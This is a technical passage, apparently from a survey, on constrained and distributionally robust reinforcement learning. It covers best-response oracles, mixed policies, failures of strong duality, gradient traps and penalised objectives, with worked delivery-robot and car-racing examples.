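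### Why the average is nearly optimal

Let $\rho_T$ be a bound on the average regret of the weight updates, so that the average of $L(\pi_t,\lambda_t)$ over $T$ rounds exceeds the lowest average for any fixed weight by at most $\rho_T$. Then for every policy $\pi$,

$$L(\pi,\bar\lambda)-\varepsilon\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}L(\pi_t,\lambda_t)\;\le\;\min_{\lambda}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}L(\pi_t,\lambda)+\rho_T\;=\;\min_\lambda L(\bar\pi,\lambda)+\rho_T.$$

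The first inequality follows from the oracle's guarantee, averaged over rounds, and the second from the definition of regret. The final equality holds because the value of a mixture is the average of its members' values. The gap is therefore at most $\varepsilon+\rho_T$, the same form of bound that Chemingui and colleagues prove for recorded data.

Now let $\pi^\star$ be the best feasible mixture. Since it is feasible, $L(\pi^\star,\bar\lambda)\ge V_r(\pi^\star)$. Setting $\lambda=0$ on the right shows that $\bar\pi$ loses at most $\varepsilon+\rho_T$ in reward. For safety, let $v$ be the amount by which $\bar\pi$ misses the threshold and $\lambda^\star<\lambda_{\max}$ the weight that solves the dual. Setting $\lambda=\lambda_{\max}$ gives $V_r(\bar\pi)-\lambda_{\max}v\ge V_r(\pi^\star)-\varepsilon-\rho_T$, while strong duality gives $V_r(\bar\pi)-\lambda^\star v\le V_r(\pi^\star)$. Subtracting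 one from the other,

$$v\le\frac{\varepsilon+\rho_T}{\lambda_{\max}-\lambda^\star}.$$

With a suitable step size, gradient descent has $\rho_T\le\lambda_{\max}G/\sqrt T$, where $G$ is the largest possible distance between $V_u$ and the threshold. In the example, $G=3$ and $\lambda_{\max}=2$, so $\rho_T$ is at most 0.1 after 3,600 rounds. If the oracle error is 0.05, the mixture loses at most 0.15 in reward and misses the threshold by at most 0.13. Each round requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem. An inexact oracle can also make the measured gap up to $\varepsilon$ smaller than the true gap.

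### The trouble with a mixed policy

The equal mixture of A and C meets the threshold only on average. Whenever the draw selects A, the robot follows a policy whose expected safety is 3 below the threshold, and the operator could know this before the robot moves. This may be acceptable if the threshold is a budget that a fleet shares, such as total battery use, because half the robots use A, half use C, and the total is within budget. If the threshold is a minimum for each robot, the half of the fleet using A violates it.

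Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* and add a practical one, that the operator must store every policy from training. That could mean storing 3,600 neural networks for the run of 3,600 rounds.

If the model is known and the states are few enough to list in a table, one can average the occupancy measures of the policies in the mixture and use the average to compute a single stationary policy with the same expected total reward and costs. Neural network policies cannot be combined this simply, because averaging two networks' parameters does not average their behaviour.

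### The method on recorded data

*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* applied the game to recorded data in 2019. The oracle is fitted Q iteration, which estimates action values through repeated regressions. In each regression, the label is the immediate combined cost plus the discounted value of the next action with the lowest estimated cost. A second routine, fitted Q evaluation, replaces that action with the one a given policy would take, and so estimates the policy's cost and constraint values. The constraint weights follow an exponentiated-gradient rule, which multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on how far the latest policy is from the corresponding limit, then rescales the weights to a fixed total $B$. An extra coordinate holds any part of $B$ not assigned to the constraints.

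The first experiment used an $8\times8$ grid with holes and 5,000 recorded runs. The limit on the probability of falling into a hole was 0.1, about three quarters of the rate in the data. The returned policy met this limit and approached the performance of a policy trained online without a constraint.

The gap closed much faster than the theory guarantees. For $m$ constraints with values up to $\overline G$, the theorem's bound is $16B^2\overline G^2\log(m+1)/\omega^2$ rounds. With the experiment's $B=30$, $\overline G=1$ and a tolerance of $\omega=0.1$, the bound is about a million rounds at a step size of 0.0008. The experiment used a step size of 50, so its success doesn't test the theorem.

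The second experiment was a simulated car race with images as input, about 94,000 recorded transitions and two limits, one on braking and one on distance from the lane centre. Each limit was 75% of the level an unconstrained driver reached. The mixture met both limits and drove about as well as an online policy that ignored them. In a grid search over fixed weights, only about 10% of the resulting policies met both limits. This supports adjusting the weights during training, at least when the objectives conflict as strongly as they do here.

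Individual policies in the car-racing mixture also almost always met the limits, so drawing an unsafe one was unlikely. The paper suggests deploying the single member with the best estimated values. In the delivery example, this would select C, with reward 3, because B never enters the mixture.

### Weaker oracles and wider constraints

Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, extended the game from thresholds to any convex set of acceptable expected measurements. For example, a designer can require a robot to spread its time almost evenly over an area. Their algorithm, ApproPO, chooses a vector of weights of length at most 1 that measures how far the current average lies outside the set. After $T$ rounds the distance to the set exceeds the smallest possible distance by at most

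$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\left(\frac{M}{1-\gamma}+\varepsilon_1\right)+\varepsilon_0+2\varepsilon_1,$$

where $M$ bounds the size of a measurement, $\varepsilon_0$ is the oracle's error and $\varepsilon_1$ is the error in estimating a policy's measurements. This bound applies when the target set is a cone, and a small change to the problem extends it to other convex sets.

If the aim is only to find a feasible policy, a weaker oracle is enough. It must return a policy scoring at least $-\varepsilon_0$ whenever some policy scores 0 or more, so training can stop once the score reaches $-\varepsilon_0$. The algorithm also keeps earlier policies and reuses one if it already meets this threshold under the new weights. To maximise reward, the algorithm can add a reward level as a constraint and run a binary search over that level.

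Miryoosefi and colleagues tested ApproPO on a small grid with rocks, using an actor-critic solver as the oracle and limiting the discounted probability of hitting a rock to 0.2. ApproPO and RCPO, a method that updates one policy and its weights together, both met the limit after about 8,000 steps, with about the same reward. The repeated oracle calls therefore needed no extra data here, though the task was easy. Nearly all the computing time went into the oracle, which trained 8,704 network parameters, while the outer loop adjusted only 2 weights, or 66 when the agent also had to spread out over the grid.

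### Deep reinforcement learning as an inexact oracle

Instead of limiting a plain expected total, Lee and colleagues use optimised certainty equivalents, a family of risk measures that give bad outcomes extra weight. One example is conditional value at risk, the average over the worst fraction $\beta$ of outcomes. For a safety score $u$ it is

$$\max_z\left\{z-\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(z-u,0)\big]\right\},$$

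where the expectation is over the discounted states and actions that the policy visits. If $u$ is 1 on 95% of steps and 0 on the rest, the mean is 0.95 but the worst tenth averages only 0.5. For fixed $z$ the expression is the mean of a modified score per step, so the oracle again solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. After each call the algorithm adjusts $z$ as well as $\lambda$.

In the experiments, the oracle is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common deep learning method with no guarantee of finding the best policy. The theory models the oracle's error by assuming that the gradients used to update $\lambda$ and $z$, when computed from the returned policy, are within $\delta$ of those from an optimal policy.

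A small error in the score does not ensure a small $\delta$. At $\lambda=5/6$, A and C have the same score, but A misses the threshold by 3 and C exceeds it by 3, so their gradients differ by 6. The best score also has a kink at $5/6$, whereas the theorem requires it to vary smoothly. Lee and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise where smoothness fails.

Under these assumptions, the algorithm reaches a point where no small change in $z$ helps much. To reach an accuracy of 0.1, $\delta$ must be of order 0.01. With noisy gradients, the number of oracle calls grows as $1/\epsilon^8$, so halving the error takes 256 times as many calls. The theorem concerns $z$ and does not guarantee that the returned policy is feasible. In the formal version, the algorithm returns the policy from a randomly chosen round, which brings back the problem with mixtures.

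The navigation experiments compared this method with PPO trained without a constraint. Cost is the number of steps that broke a safety rule, averaged over the last ten test episodes.

| Task | Cost, plain PPO | Cost, constrained | Reward, plain PPO | Reward, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
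| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The constrained agents broke no rules in these tests, which is good evidence that an inexact oracle can be enough to control safety. The evidence on reward is weaker. The Button agent lost 89% of its reward, and the comparison does not show whether another safe policy would have lost less. The method also takes a lot of computation, because each update of the weights requires a new, approximately optimal policy.

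### Guarantees for the final policy

Recent theory focuses on the last iterate, the policy the algorithm holds when it stops. In the plain game this policy may be A or C, depending on the round. Lu and colleagues prevent jumps between the two by adding to the objective $\tau$ times the policy's entropy, which measures how randomly it chooses actions. Each weight then has exactly one best policy, which changes gradually as the weight changes.

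Suppose the robot chooses its route with one action at the start. With the entropy term, the best response picks each route with probability proportional to $\exp(L/\tau)$. At $\lambda=5/6$ and $\tau=0.5$, the probabilities are 42% for A, 16% for B and 42% for C. The expected safety is exactly 6, so the weight stops changing and the algorithm converges to this single policy. Its reward is 5.42, below the optimum of 5.5, and a smaller $\tau$ narrows the difference.

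The operator now needs to store only one policy, but the robot still takes route A in 42% of runs. A last-iterate guarantee does not remove this randomness, because the optimal policy of a CMDP may itself have to randomise. A designer who needs every run to use a safe route has to change the constraint or the policy class.

The entropy term also solves the problem of tied policies. With $m$ constraints and per-step scores between 0 and 1, Lu and colleagues prove that an oracle whose regularised score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best produces a gradient error of at most

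$$\frac{\sqrt{2m\,\varepsilon}}{(1-\gamma)^{3/2}\sqrt{\tau}}.$$

For one constraint, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\tau=0.1$, keeping this bound below 0.1 requires $\varepsilon\le5\times10^{-7}$. The natural policy gradient solver can reach this accuracy in small tabular problems because its error shrinks by a constant factor per step.

An algorithm can also solve each problem only partially. The weight changes little between rounds, so the previous policy is close to the new best response, and a single policy update may be enough. The table shows how the bound on total policy-gradient evaluations depends on this choice, ignoring constants and logarithms.

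| Policy updates per weight update | Growth of the bound | At $\epsilon=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to solve each problem accurately | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | 100 |
| One, from any starting policy | $\epsilon^{-5}$ | 100,000 |
| One, from a nearly optimal starting policy | $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ | 3,200 |

These bounds imply that a more accurate oracle reduces total computation, even though each call takes longer. Unlike most earlier last-iterate results, the bounds do not require the starting distribution to cover every state. In experiments on small tabular problems, the single-update version with a good start converged without oscillating and faster than five earlier methods.

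These results assume that the algorithm can evaluate policies accurately. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, study an agent that has to explore an unknown environment. They use two oracles, one that returns optimistic value estimates and one that fits the updated policy into a compact class. The error of the final policy is of order

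$$\epsilon+\frac{H^{5/3}}{\xi^{1/3}}\,\epsilon_{\text{act}}^{1/3},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in a run, $\xi$ is the margin by which some policy meets every constraint, and $\epsilon_{\text{act}}$ is the policy-fitting error. The cube root makes small fitting errors costly. For $H=10$ and $\xi=1$, a fitting error of 0.001 contributes about 4.6, when the largest possible total reward is 10.

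For small tables, where the fit can be exact, Tran and colleagues reduce the number of training runs from order $\epsilon^{-14}$ in earlier work to $\epsilon^{-6}$. At $\epsilon=0.1$, this is a 100-million-fold reduction, ignoring constants. On a small synthetic problem, their method fluctuated much less over 30 random seeds with regularisation than without it. They leave extending the guarantee to neural-network policies for future work.

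## Why worst-case models break the best-response oracle

With one model, reward and safety are totals over the same runs, so the best-response oracle solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the combined reward $r+\lambda u$. Under an uncertainty set, the worst model for reward may differ from the worst model for safety, and the oracle can no longer simply maximise this combined reward. Strong duality can then fail, and gradient methods can get stuck even with the right weight $\lambda$. Mixing policies restores duality, but the algorithm still has to compute the best response.

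The Lagrangian is still $L(\pi,\lambda)=V_r(\pi)+\lambda\big(V_u(\pi)-b\big)$, but $V_r$ and $V_u$ are now worst-case values. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) has a minus sign before $\lambda$, although it also requires safety to stay above a threshold. With a minus sign, a larger $\lambda$ would favour unsafe policies, so the account below uses a plus sign for that paper's results too.

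### Two worst cases do not add up to one

For every policy,

$$V_r(\pi)+\lambda V_u(\pi)\;\le\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\big[V_{r,P}(\pi)+\lambda V_{u,P}(\pi)\big].$$

On the left-hand side, the opponent may choose one model to lower the reward and another to lower safety, whereas on the right it must choose a single model for both. The right-hand side is the robust value of the combined reward. Standard robust methods can maximise it if the uncertainty set is rectangular, but it is the wrong objective. The delivery example at $\lambda=1$ shows the difference.

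| Policy | $V_r+V_u$ | $r+u$ under $P_1$ | $r+u$ under $P_2$ | Worst case of $r+u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 + 3 = 11 | 15 | 13 | 13 |
| B | 5 + 6 = 11 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| C | 3 + 9 = 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The correct best response is C. A solver for the combined reward would return A or B, because it values each of them at 2 more than the designer is guaranteed to get.

Dynamic programming has a related problem because it works backward through a task and summarises everything that happens after a state in one number. Suppose a run begins in state $s_0$, from which the environment moves the robot to $s_1$ or $s_2$, where it stays. Policy X earns reward 1 and safety 0 per step in $s_1$, and reward 0 and safety 1 per step in $s_2$. Policy Y earns half of each in both states. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda=1$, discounted reward and safety sum to 10 for both policies, whether from $s_1$ or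 from $s_2$. From $s_0$, however, X has a worst-case reward of 0 (if the robot goes to $s_2$) and a worst-case safety of 0 (if it goes to $s_1$), while Y has 4.5 of each, so the worst-case sums are 0 for X and 9 for Y. An algorithm that stores only the sum for each later state cannot distinguish the two policies.

The algorithm could store reward and safety separately, but it would then often find one continuation with more reward and another with more safety. The better choice would depend on what the policy does elsewhere.

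Linear programming fails for a different reason. The linear program for a CMDP searches for one occupancy measure and computes both reward and safety from it. With worst-case models, the reward depends on the occupancy measure under one model and safety on the occupancy measure under another, and the requirement that both come from the same policy is not linear. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues note that robust MDPs have a convex formulation, but it is convex in a transformed value function rather than in the occupancy measure, which makes constraints hard to add.

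### Strong duality can fail

In a CMDP, strong duality holds over all stationary policies if one of them is strictly feasible. Ma and colleagues constructed a robust problem with two states in which strong duality fails over the same class. The agent earns reward 1 for each step in $s_0$ and safety 1 for each step in $s_1$. In $s_0$ it can stay or try to leave. An attempt to leave fails with probability $p$, and the designer knows only that $p$ is between 0.25 and 0.75. From $s_1$ the agent always returns to $s_0$.

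A policy is then a single number $x$, the probability of trying to leave. The reward is lowest when leaving usually succeeds ($p=0.25$), and safety is lowest when leaving usually fails ($p=0.75$). At $\gamma=0.5$ the robust values are

$$V_r(x)=\frac{1}{0.5+0.1875\,x},\qquad V_u(x)=\frac{0.125\,x}{0.5+0.0625\,x}.$$

Ma and colleagues set the threshold to 1 and report a gap of 21/22. No policy can reach that threshold, because $V_u$ is at most 2/9, so this number is not a real duality gap. Their formulas do produce a gap at thresholds that some policy can exceed. For $b=0.1$ the relevant policies are these:

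| Policy | Robust reward | Robust safety |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 2 | 0 |
| Try to leave with probability 0.42 | 1.727 | 0.1 |
| Always try to leave | 1.455 | 0.222 |

The best feasible stationary policy tries to leave 42% of the time and has a reward of 1.727. The dual value is 1.755, which is 0.027 too high. An exact best-response oracle returns "always stay" when $\lambda$ is below 2.45 and "always try to leave" when $\lambda$ is above 2.45. It never returns the policy in the middle row, just as it never returned B from the three delivery policies. The oracle missed B because that class had only three members, but it misses the middle policy even though this class contains every stationary policy.

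If $p$ were known, there would be no gap. Each step would yield either one unit of reward or one unit of safety, so the two totals would add up to 2 for every policy, and all policies would lie on a straight line in the plot of reward against safety. With two worst-case models, the totals of the middle policy add up to only 1.827. It lies below the line between the other two policies, so it does not maximise any weighted sum of reward and safety.

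The standard proof of strong duality fails at the step that averages two policies. Suppose a mixed policy always stays in 55% of runs and always tries to leave in the other 45%. Its reward is 1.755 and its safety is 0.1. In a CMDP, some stationary policy would match both numbers. Here, a stationary policy must try to leave with probability 0.37 to match the reward at $p=0.25$, but with probability 0.42 to match the safety at $p=0.75$, so no stationary policy can match both.

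Wang, Miao and Zou (2022) had already shown in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the set of all policies' occupancy measures need not be convex when each is taken under that policy's worst-case model. The usual proof therefore did not apply, though its conclusion might still have been true.

A gap of 0.027 is less than 2% of the reward, and the example does not show how large gaps are in realistic problems. Ma and colleagues also point out that a primal-dual algorithm (one that updates policy and weight together) may still reach the best policy despite a gap. But the gap removes the usual guarantee that it will, and they propose RRPO, an algorithm that works on the constraint directly instead.

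### Gradient steps can get stuck

Even if strong duality holds and the algorithm is given the right weight, it still has to find the policy that maximises $L$ at that weight. Gradient ascent is the natural method when dynamic and linear programming are unavailable, because it needs only the gradients of the two robust values. With a single model, gradient ascent over all stationary policies finds a best response, provided that runs can start in every state, but with two models it can stop at a poor policy.

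For example, a robot drives to a gate and then on to a customer. On each leg it can hurry, which lowers safety by 0.5, or go slowly. If it hurries to the gate, the gate is open when it arrives. If it goes slowly, the gate may be open or closed, and the designer does not know which. A closed gate ends the run. Beyond the gate, hurrying earns a reward of 2 for punctual delivery and going slowly earns nothing.

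Let $x$ be the probability of hurrying on the first leg and $y$ on the second. The reward is lowest if the gate closes, because the robot then reaches the second leg only by hurrying on the first. Safety is lowest if the gate stays open, because the robot then always reaches the second leg, where it may hurry again. Ignoring discounting and a constant, the Lagrangian at $\lambda=1$ is

$$L(x,y)=2xy-\tfrac12x-\tfrac12y.$$

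The robot scores 0 if it always goes slowly and 1 if it always hurries, but it scores −0.08 if it hurries 10% of the time on each leg. In the worst-case model for reward, hurrying earns reward only if the robot does it on both legs, while in the worst-case model for safety, each leg on which it hurries adds a penalty. Gradient ascent therefore returns to "always slow" if it starts with the probability of hurrying below 0.25 on both legs.

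Starting some runs beyond the gate does not necessarily help. If 10% of runs start there, "always slow" is still a trap. If the gate were known to close, the same change would remove the trap, because the robot would learn to hurry on the second leg and would then benefit from hurrying on the first.

Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues proved that this can happen at any discount factor. Their example has two models and two policies, $\pi_1$, which always takes action $a_1$, and $\pi_2$, which always takes $a_2$. For both policies, $P_1$ is the worst model for the objective and $P_2$ is the worst model for the constraint. A small shift from $\pi_2$ towards $a_1$ improves the objective under $P_1$ and worsens the constraint under $P_2$ by the same amount. The sum of the two gradients is then the same for both actions in every state. Because probabilities must add up to 1, equal gradients for both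 actions leave the policy unchanged, and gradient steps stop at $\pi_2$ although $\pi_1$ has a better Lagrangian value. A slight change to the example makes $\pi_2$ strictly better than all nearby policies, so the algorithm does not escape even after a small random perturbation.

Their theorem also gives the size of the loss. For every $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 there is a problem with a strict local optimum whose Lagrangian value is worse than the best by at least

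$$\frac{3\gamma}{16(1-\gamma)}.$$

This loss is 0.125 at $\gamma=0.4$ and 1.69 at $\gamma=0.9$. Costs are at most 1 per step, so the total cost at $\gamma=0.9$ is at most 10, and the loss is about 17% of that. The starting distribution covers every state, and the weight solves the dual for a suitable threshold, so neither poor coverage nor a badly chosen weight can explain the trap. The paper's erratum cites the hardness proofs of Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues and withdraws a different theorem.

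A robust problem can have a strict local optimum that is not global even without constraints. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) constructs a three-stage example.

Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues tested a Lagrangian method on small random problems with five constraints, using policy gradients for the best response and averaging results over ten random seeds. The method did not find a feasible policy when the uncertainty set contained all models within a given distance of a nominal one. A variant that averaged the action probabilities of past policies also failed when the set was a list of five models. With a single model, averaging occupancy measures came close to the optimum. The Lagrangian approach is unreliable even on small problems, although these tests do not separate the effect of a duality gap from that of a gradient trap.

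### What earlier gradient methods proved

Researchers had used gradient methods on the robust Lagrangian before these failures were known. *Robust Constrained-MDPs* (Russel, Benosman and Van Baar, 2020) estimates the worst-case values of a policy and inserts them into the ordinary policy gradient formula. Wang and colleagues explain that this formula ignores that changing the policy can also change which model is worst. The update may therefore not follow the gradient of the robust value, and the method has no proof of convergence. Wang and colleagues make the same criticism of Mankowitz and colleagues' 2020 method for continuous control.

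Wang and colleagues replaced this heuristic with the true gradient of the Lagrangian. Their algorithm alternates between a step that adjusts $\lambda$ and a step that improves the policy. They proved three things about it:

- If some policy exceeds the threshold by a margin $\zeta$, the best weight is at most $2/(\zeta(1-\gamma))$. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $\zeta=1$ this is 20, so the algorithm can restrict its search to a known range.
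- If the gradients change smoothly, the algorithm comes within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of a stationary point, where neither update changes much, after a number of steps of order $\epsilon^{-4}$.
- If the weight at that point lies strictly below its upper limit, the policy violates the constraint by at most $2\epsilon$.

Ma and colleagues describe the method as assuming strong duality, but Wang and colleagues warn that it may fail. They claim only to find a stationary point of the dual problem, which may be a trap like "always slow", and did not prove that the policy earns close to the highest feasible reward.

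Worst-case values often have kinks where the worst model changes, which violates the smoothness condition. For one type of uncertainty set, Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the minimum with a smooth approximation. In experiments on random problems, a frozen-lake grid and a taxi simulation, their algorithm met the constraint in the worst case and earned more reward than the older heuristic. A method that ignored model uncertainty earned even more, but its policies violated the constraint in the worst case. These results give some support to the safety guarantee, but the experiments compared reward only with other methods, not with the optimum.

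### Mixed policies restore duality

In the example of Ma and colleagues, a mixed policy reached the dual value that no stationary policy could. Zhang and colleagues build on this effect. They start from deterministic policies, which pick one action in each state, and add all mixtures of them to the policy class. They define the robust value of a mixture as the average of its members' robust values:

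$$V_r(\bar\pi)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,V_r(\pi_i),$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the probability of drawing $\pi_i$. Both $V_r$ and $V_u$ are then linear in these probabilities, as in a CMDP, and strong duality holds if some mixture is strictly feasible.

The definition is cautious because it lets the opponent see which policy the agent has drawn before choosing a model. A mixture's true worst case is therefore at least as good as its defined value, and sometimes better. In the start-good-bad example, a policy that always takes the same action has a worst-case total of 0, so the definition also assigns 0 to an equal mixture of the two such policies. But this mixture has an expected total of 2.37 under either model, because the agent draws the correct action half the time.

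Ma and colleagues object that this changes the problem. Their counterexample concerns ordinary stationary policies, so the two results are compatible, but duality for mixtures doesn't help a designer who needs a stationary policy. Mixtures also have the earlier problem with individual runs. In the 55:45 mixture above, the agent draws "always stay" in 55% of runs and earns no safety in those runs.

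For designers who can accept mixtures, Zhang and colleagues propose a meta-algorithm with two subroutines left to fill in. It plays the same repeated game as in a CMDP, with a best-response subroutine choosing the policies and a no-regret rule adjusting the weight. The earlier proof still holds because it uses only the linearity of $L$ and the guarantees of the two subroutines. The weight update is routine, but the convergence theorem assumes exact best responses and exact evaluation, so nearly all of the difficulty is now in the best-response subroutine.

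### The missing best response

To compute a best response, Zhang and colleagues try to adapt policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Let $P^\circ$ be the nominal model. For a policy $\pi$ and a guess $v$ of its combined value in each state, they define an update

$$[T^\pi v](s)=(r+\lambda u)(s,\pi(s))+\gamma\sum_{s'}P^\circ(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,v(s')+\gamma\,\big(D^\pi_r(s)+\lambda D^\pi_u(s)\big).$$

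The first two terms are those of an ordinary MDP under the nominal model. The corrections $D^\pi_r$ and $D^\pi_u$ are the amounts by which the expected next value falls when the nominal next-state distribution gives way to the worst one for reward and the worst one for safety:

$$D^\pi_r(s)=\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,\pi(s)}}\sum_{s'}\big(p(s')-P^\circ(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\big)\,V^\pi_r(s'),$$

where $V^\pi_r(s')$ is the robust reward from state $s'$ onward, and similarly for safety. Repeating the update shrinks the error in $v$ by a factor of $\gamma$ each time, so it converges to the correct value $V^\pi_r+\lambda V^\pi_u$.

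The difficulty is therefore in improving the policy, not evaluating it. The greedy choice would be to pick the best action in each state separately. But the corrections depend on $V^\pi_r$ and $V^\pi_u$, which depend on the actions in every other state, so changing the policy in one state alters the corrections in others.

Zhang and colleagues get around this by assuming two oracles. The evaluation oracle applies $T^\pi$ several times with an error of at most $\varepsilon$. The improvement oracle returns a policy for which $T^\pi v$ is within $\varepsilon'$ of the highest possible value in every state at once. After many iterations, the loss in the Lagrangian is at most

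$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon+\varepsilon'}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

At $\gamma=0.9$, two errors of 0.01 can together cause a loss of 2.8. A more basic problem with the improvement oracle is that different states may call for different policies, so that no single policy comes close to the best in all of them. The best-response problem has become a sequence of improvement problems, and no known method solves these efficiently for general uncertainty sets.

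A better update rule might avoid the corrections. Zhang and colleagues prove that no update can have both properties that greedy policy iteration needs:

- **Linearity.** The update for a state is an average over actions, $\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)f(v)(s,a)$, where $f$ does not depend on the policy. This is what allows greedy choices.
- **Contraction.** The update shrinks errors by a factor of $\gamma$ and converges to $V^\pi_r+\lambda V^\pi_u$ for every policy.

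Suppose an update had both linearity and contraction. Take two policies that act the same way in a state $s$. By linearity, the update gives both policies the same number in $s$ when applied to the same guess $v$. Contraction then implies that their true values in $s$ differ by at most $\gamma$ times their largest difference in any state. Policies X and Y act the same way in $s_0$, but their values differ by 9 there and are equal in $s_1$ and $s_2$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the difference in $s_0$ could be at most 8.1, so no update can have both properties in this example.

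Zhang and colleagues use a different two-state example, which relies on the minus sign in their Lagrangian. With a plus sign, the example gives no contradiction, but X and Y show that the theorem still holds.

The theorem excludes methods that keep one number per state and improve the policy greedily, but not algorithms that keep more information. Zhang and colleagues suggest enlarging the state or restricting the possible value functions. Robust MDPs and CMDPs each allow greedy methods for a fixed weight, so the obstacle appears only when a problem combines worst-case models with a constraint.

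### A case where greedy choices work

There is one useful exception. In an R-contamination set, the environment follows the nominal model with probability $1-\beta$ at each step, and with probability $\beta$ the opponent chooses the next state:

$$\mathcal P_{s,a}=\{(1-\beta)P^\circ(\cdot\mid s,a)+\beta q:\; q \text{ any distribution over states}\}.$$

To lower the reward, the opponent sends the agent to the state with the lowest future reward. To lower safety, it chooses the state with the lowest future safety. In general these differ. Zhang and colleagues assume a fail state, which the agent can never leave and in which it earns neither reward nor safety. Since neither score is ever negative, the fail state is the worst destination for both, whatever the policy. One model is then the worst for reward and safety together, and the update reduces to

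$$[T^\pi v](s)=(r+\lambda u)(s,\pi(s))+\gamma(1-\beta)\sum_{s'}P^\circ(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,v(s').$$

This is the update for an ordinary MDP with discount factor $\gamma(1-\beta)$. Greedy choices work again, and any standard solver can serve as the best-response oracle.

The threshold stays the same, so a shorter horizon makes the constraint stricter. Suppose $\gamma=0.95$ and a designer requires a total discounted safety of 8. Without contamination, the discounted weights add up to 20, so a policy that earns the same safety at every step needs 0.4 per step. If $\beta$ is about 0.053, the discount factor falls to 0.90, the weights add up to 10, and the policy needs 0.8 per step.

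The simplicity comes from a crude model of danger. The chance of a sudden failure is the same after every action, so the set cannot represent a main road as less predictable than a footpath. The agent therefore plans as if every run might end early. This describes random breakdowns reasonably well but unknown tyre grip poorly.

Zhang and colleagues tested this method on a simulated car race. The car earned reward for each section of track it covered, with one constraint on slow driving and another on driving near the edge. Leaving the track by too much counted as the fail state. They reused the algorithm of *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, with fitted Q iteration as the oracle, and compared three versions that differed only in the discount factor used in training:

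| Discount factor in training | Contamination $\beta$ | Sum of discounted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.925 | 0.026 | 13.3 |
| 0.90 | 0.053 | 10 |

Each version ran for 25 rounds, which brought the duality gap below 0.01. Zhang and colleagues then changed the car's engine power, inertia, braking strength or steering angle and tested each version's mixture of 25 policies, scoring them all with the original discount factor of 0.95. The versions with shorter horizons met the constraints under more of these changes. They also earned more reward under some changes in steering.

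These results support the method on one task, with three random seeds. They do not show that the worst-case reasoning caused the improvement, because a shorter horizon can also make fitted Q iteration more accurate by giving errors fewer steps to build up. They also do not test the hard form of the best-response problem, because the fail state had already made the worst-case models for reward and safety identical.

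## The penalised robust objective

In a robust constrained MDP, there may be no weight $\lambda$ at which the best feasible policy maximises the signed Lagrangian $V_r+\lambda(V_u-b)$. Many recent methods therefore penalise constraint violations without giving credit for extra safety. This removes the duality gap, but an oracle still has to find the policy that maximises the new objective.

### Penalising only the violation

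Write $[x]_+$ for the larger of $x$ and 0. The penalised robust value of a policy is

$$F(\pi)=V_r(\pi)-\lambda\,[\,b-V_u(\pi)\,]_+,$$

where the designer fixes $\lambda>0$ before the search begins. The subtracted term is the rectified penalty. For a policy that violates the constraint, $F$ equals the signed Lagrangian, but $F$ gives no credit for spare safety. A quadratic penalty, $\beta\,[b-V_u(\pi)]_+^2$, also ignores spare safety, but it squares the violation, so small violations cost almost nothing.

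The table gives the scores of the three delivery policies with all weights set to 2.

| Policy | $V_r$ | $V_u-6$ | Signed Lagrangian | Rectified penalty | Quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −3 | 2 | 2 | −10 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 |

The signed Lagrangian selects C, which gains 6 points for being safer than the constraint requires. Both penalties select B. The signed Lagrangian does not select B at any $\lambda$, but the rectified penalty selects it at every $\lambda$ above 1, where A's score of $8-3\lambda$ falls below B's score of 5.

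The penalised value is also the Lagrangian with a cap on the multiplier:

$$F(\pi)=\min_{0\le\ell\le\lambda}\big[V_r(\pi)+\ell\,(V_u(\pi)-b)\big].$$

The minimum is at $\ell=0$ for a feasible policy and at $\ell=\lambda$ for an infeasible one. The original constrained problem has the same form without the cap $\lambda$ on $\ell$. Maximising $F$ does not need strong duality because it keeps the original order of optimisation over the policy and the weight, which the dual reverses.

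Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against fixed weights in deep learning, and their main example shows how much the rectification matters. The task is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x\le\epsilon$. At $\epsilon=0.5$ the solution is $x=\pi/6$, with cost 0.87. For any fixed weight $c$, the signed sum $\cos x+c\sin x$ is lowest at one of the two ends of the interval, so no weight gives the solution. The rectified version, $\cos x+c\,[\sin x-0.5]_+$, is lowest at $\pi/6$ for every $c$ above 1.73. Ramirez and colleagues exclude penalties on violations from their criticism because they count such penalties as proper constrained methods.

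*Position* also objects that a fixed weight hides the safety requirement. An engineer who lowers the weight relaxes the requirement, yet the change looks like routine tuning. The rectified penalty is less open to this objection because the threshold $b$ stays in the formula, so anyone can compare it with the safety achieved. But if $\lambda$ is too small, the oracle can still trade safety for reward.

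Ganguly and colleagues minimise the larger of a scaled cost and the constraint violation, rather than their sum.

### What the oracle's answer guarantees

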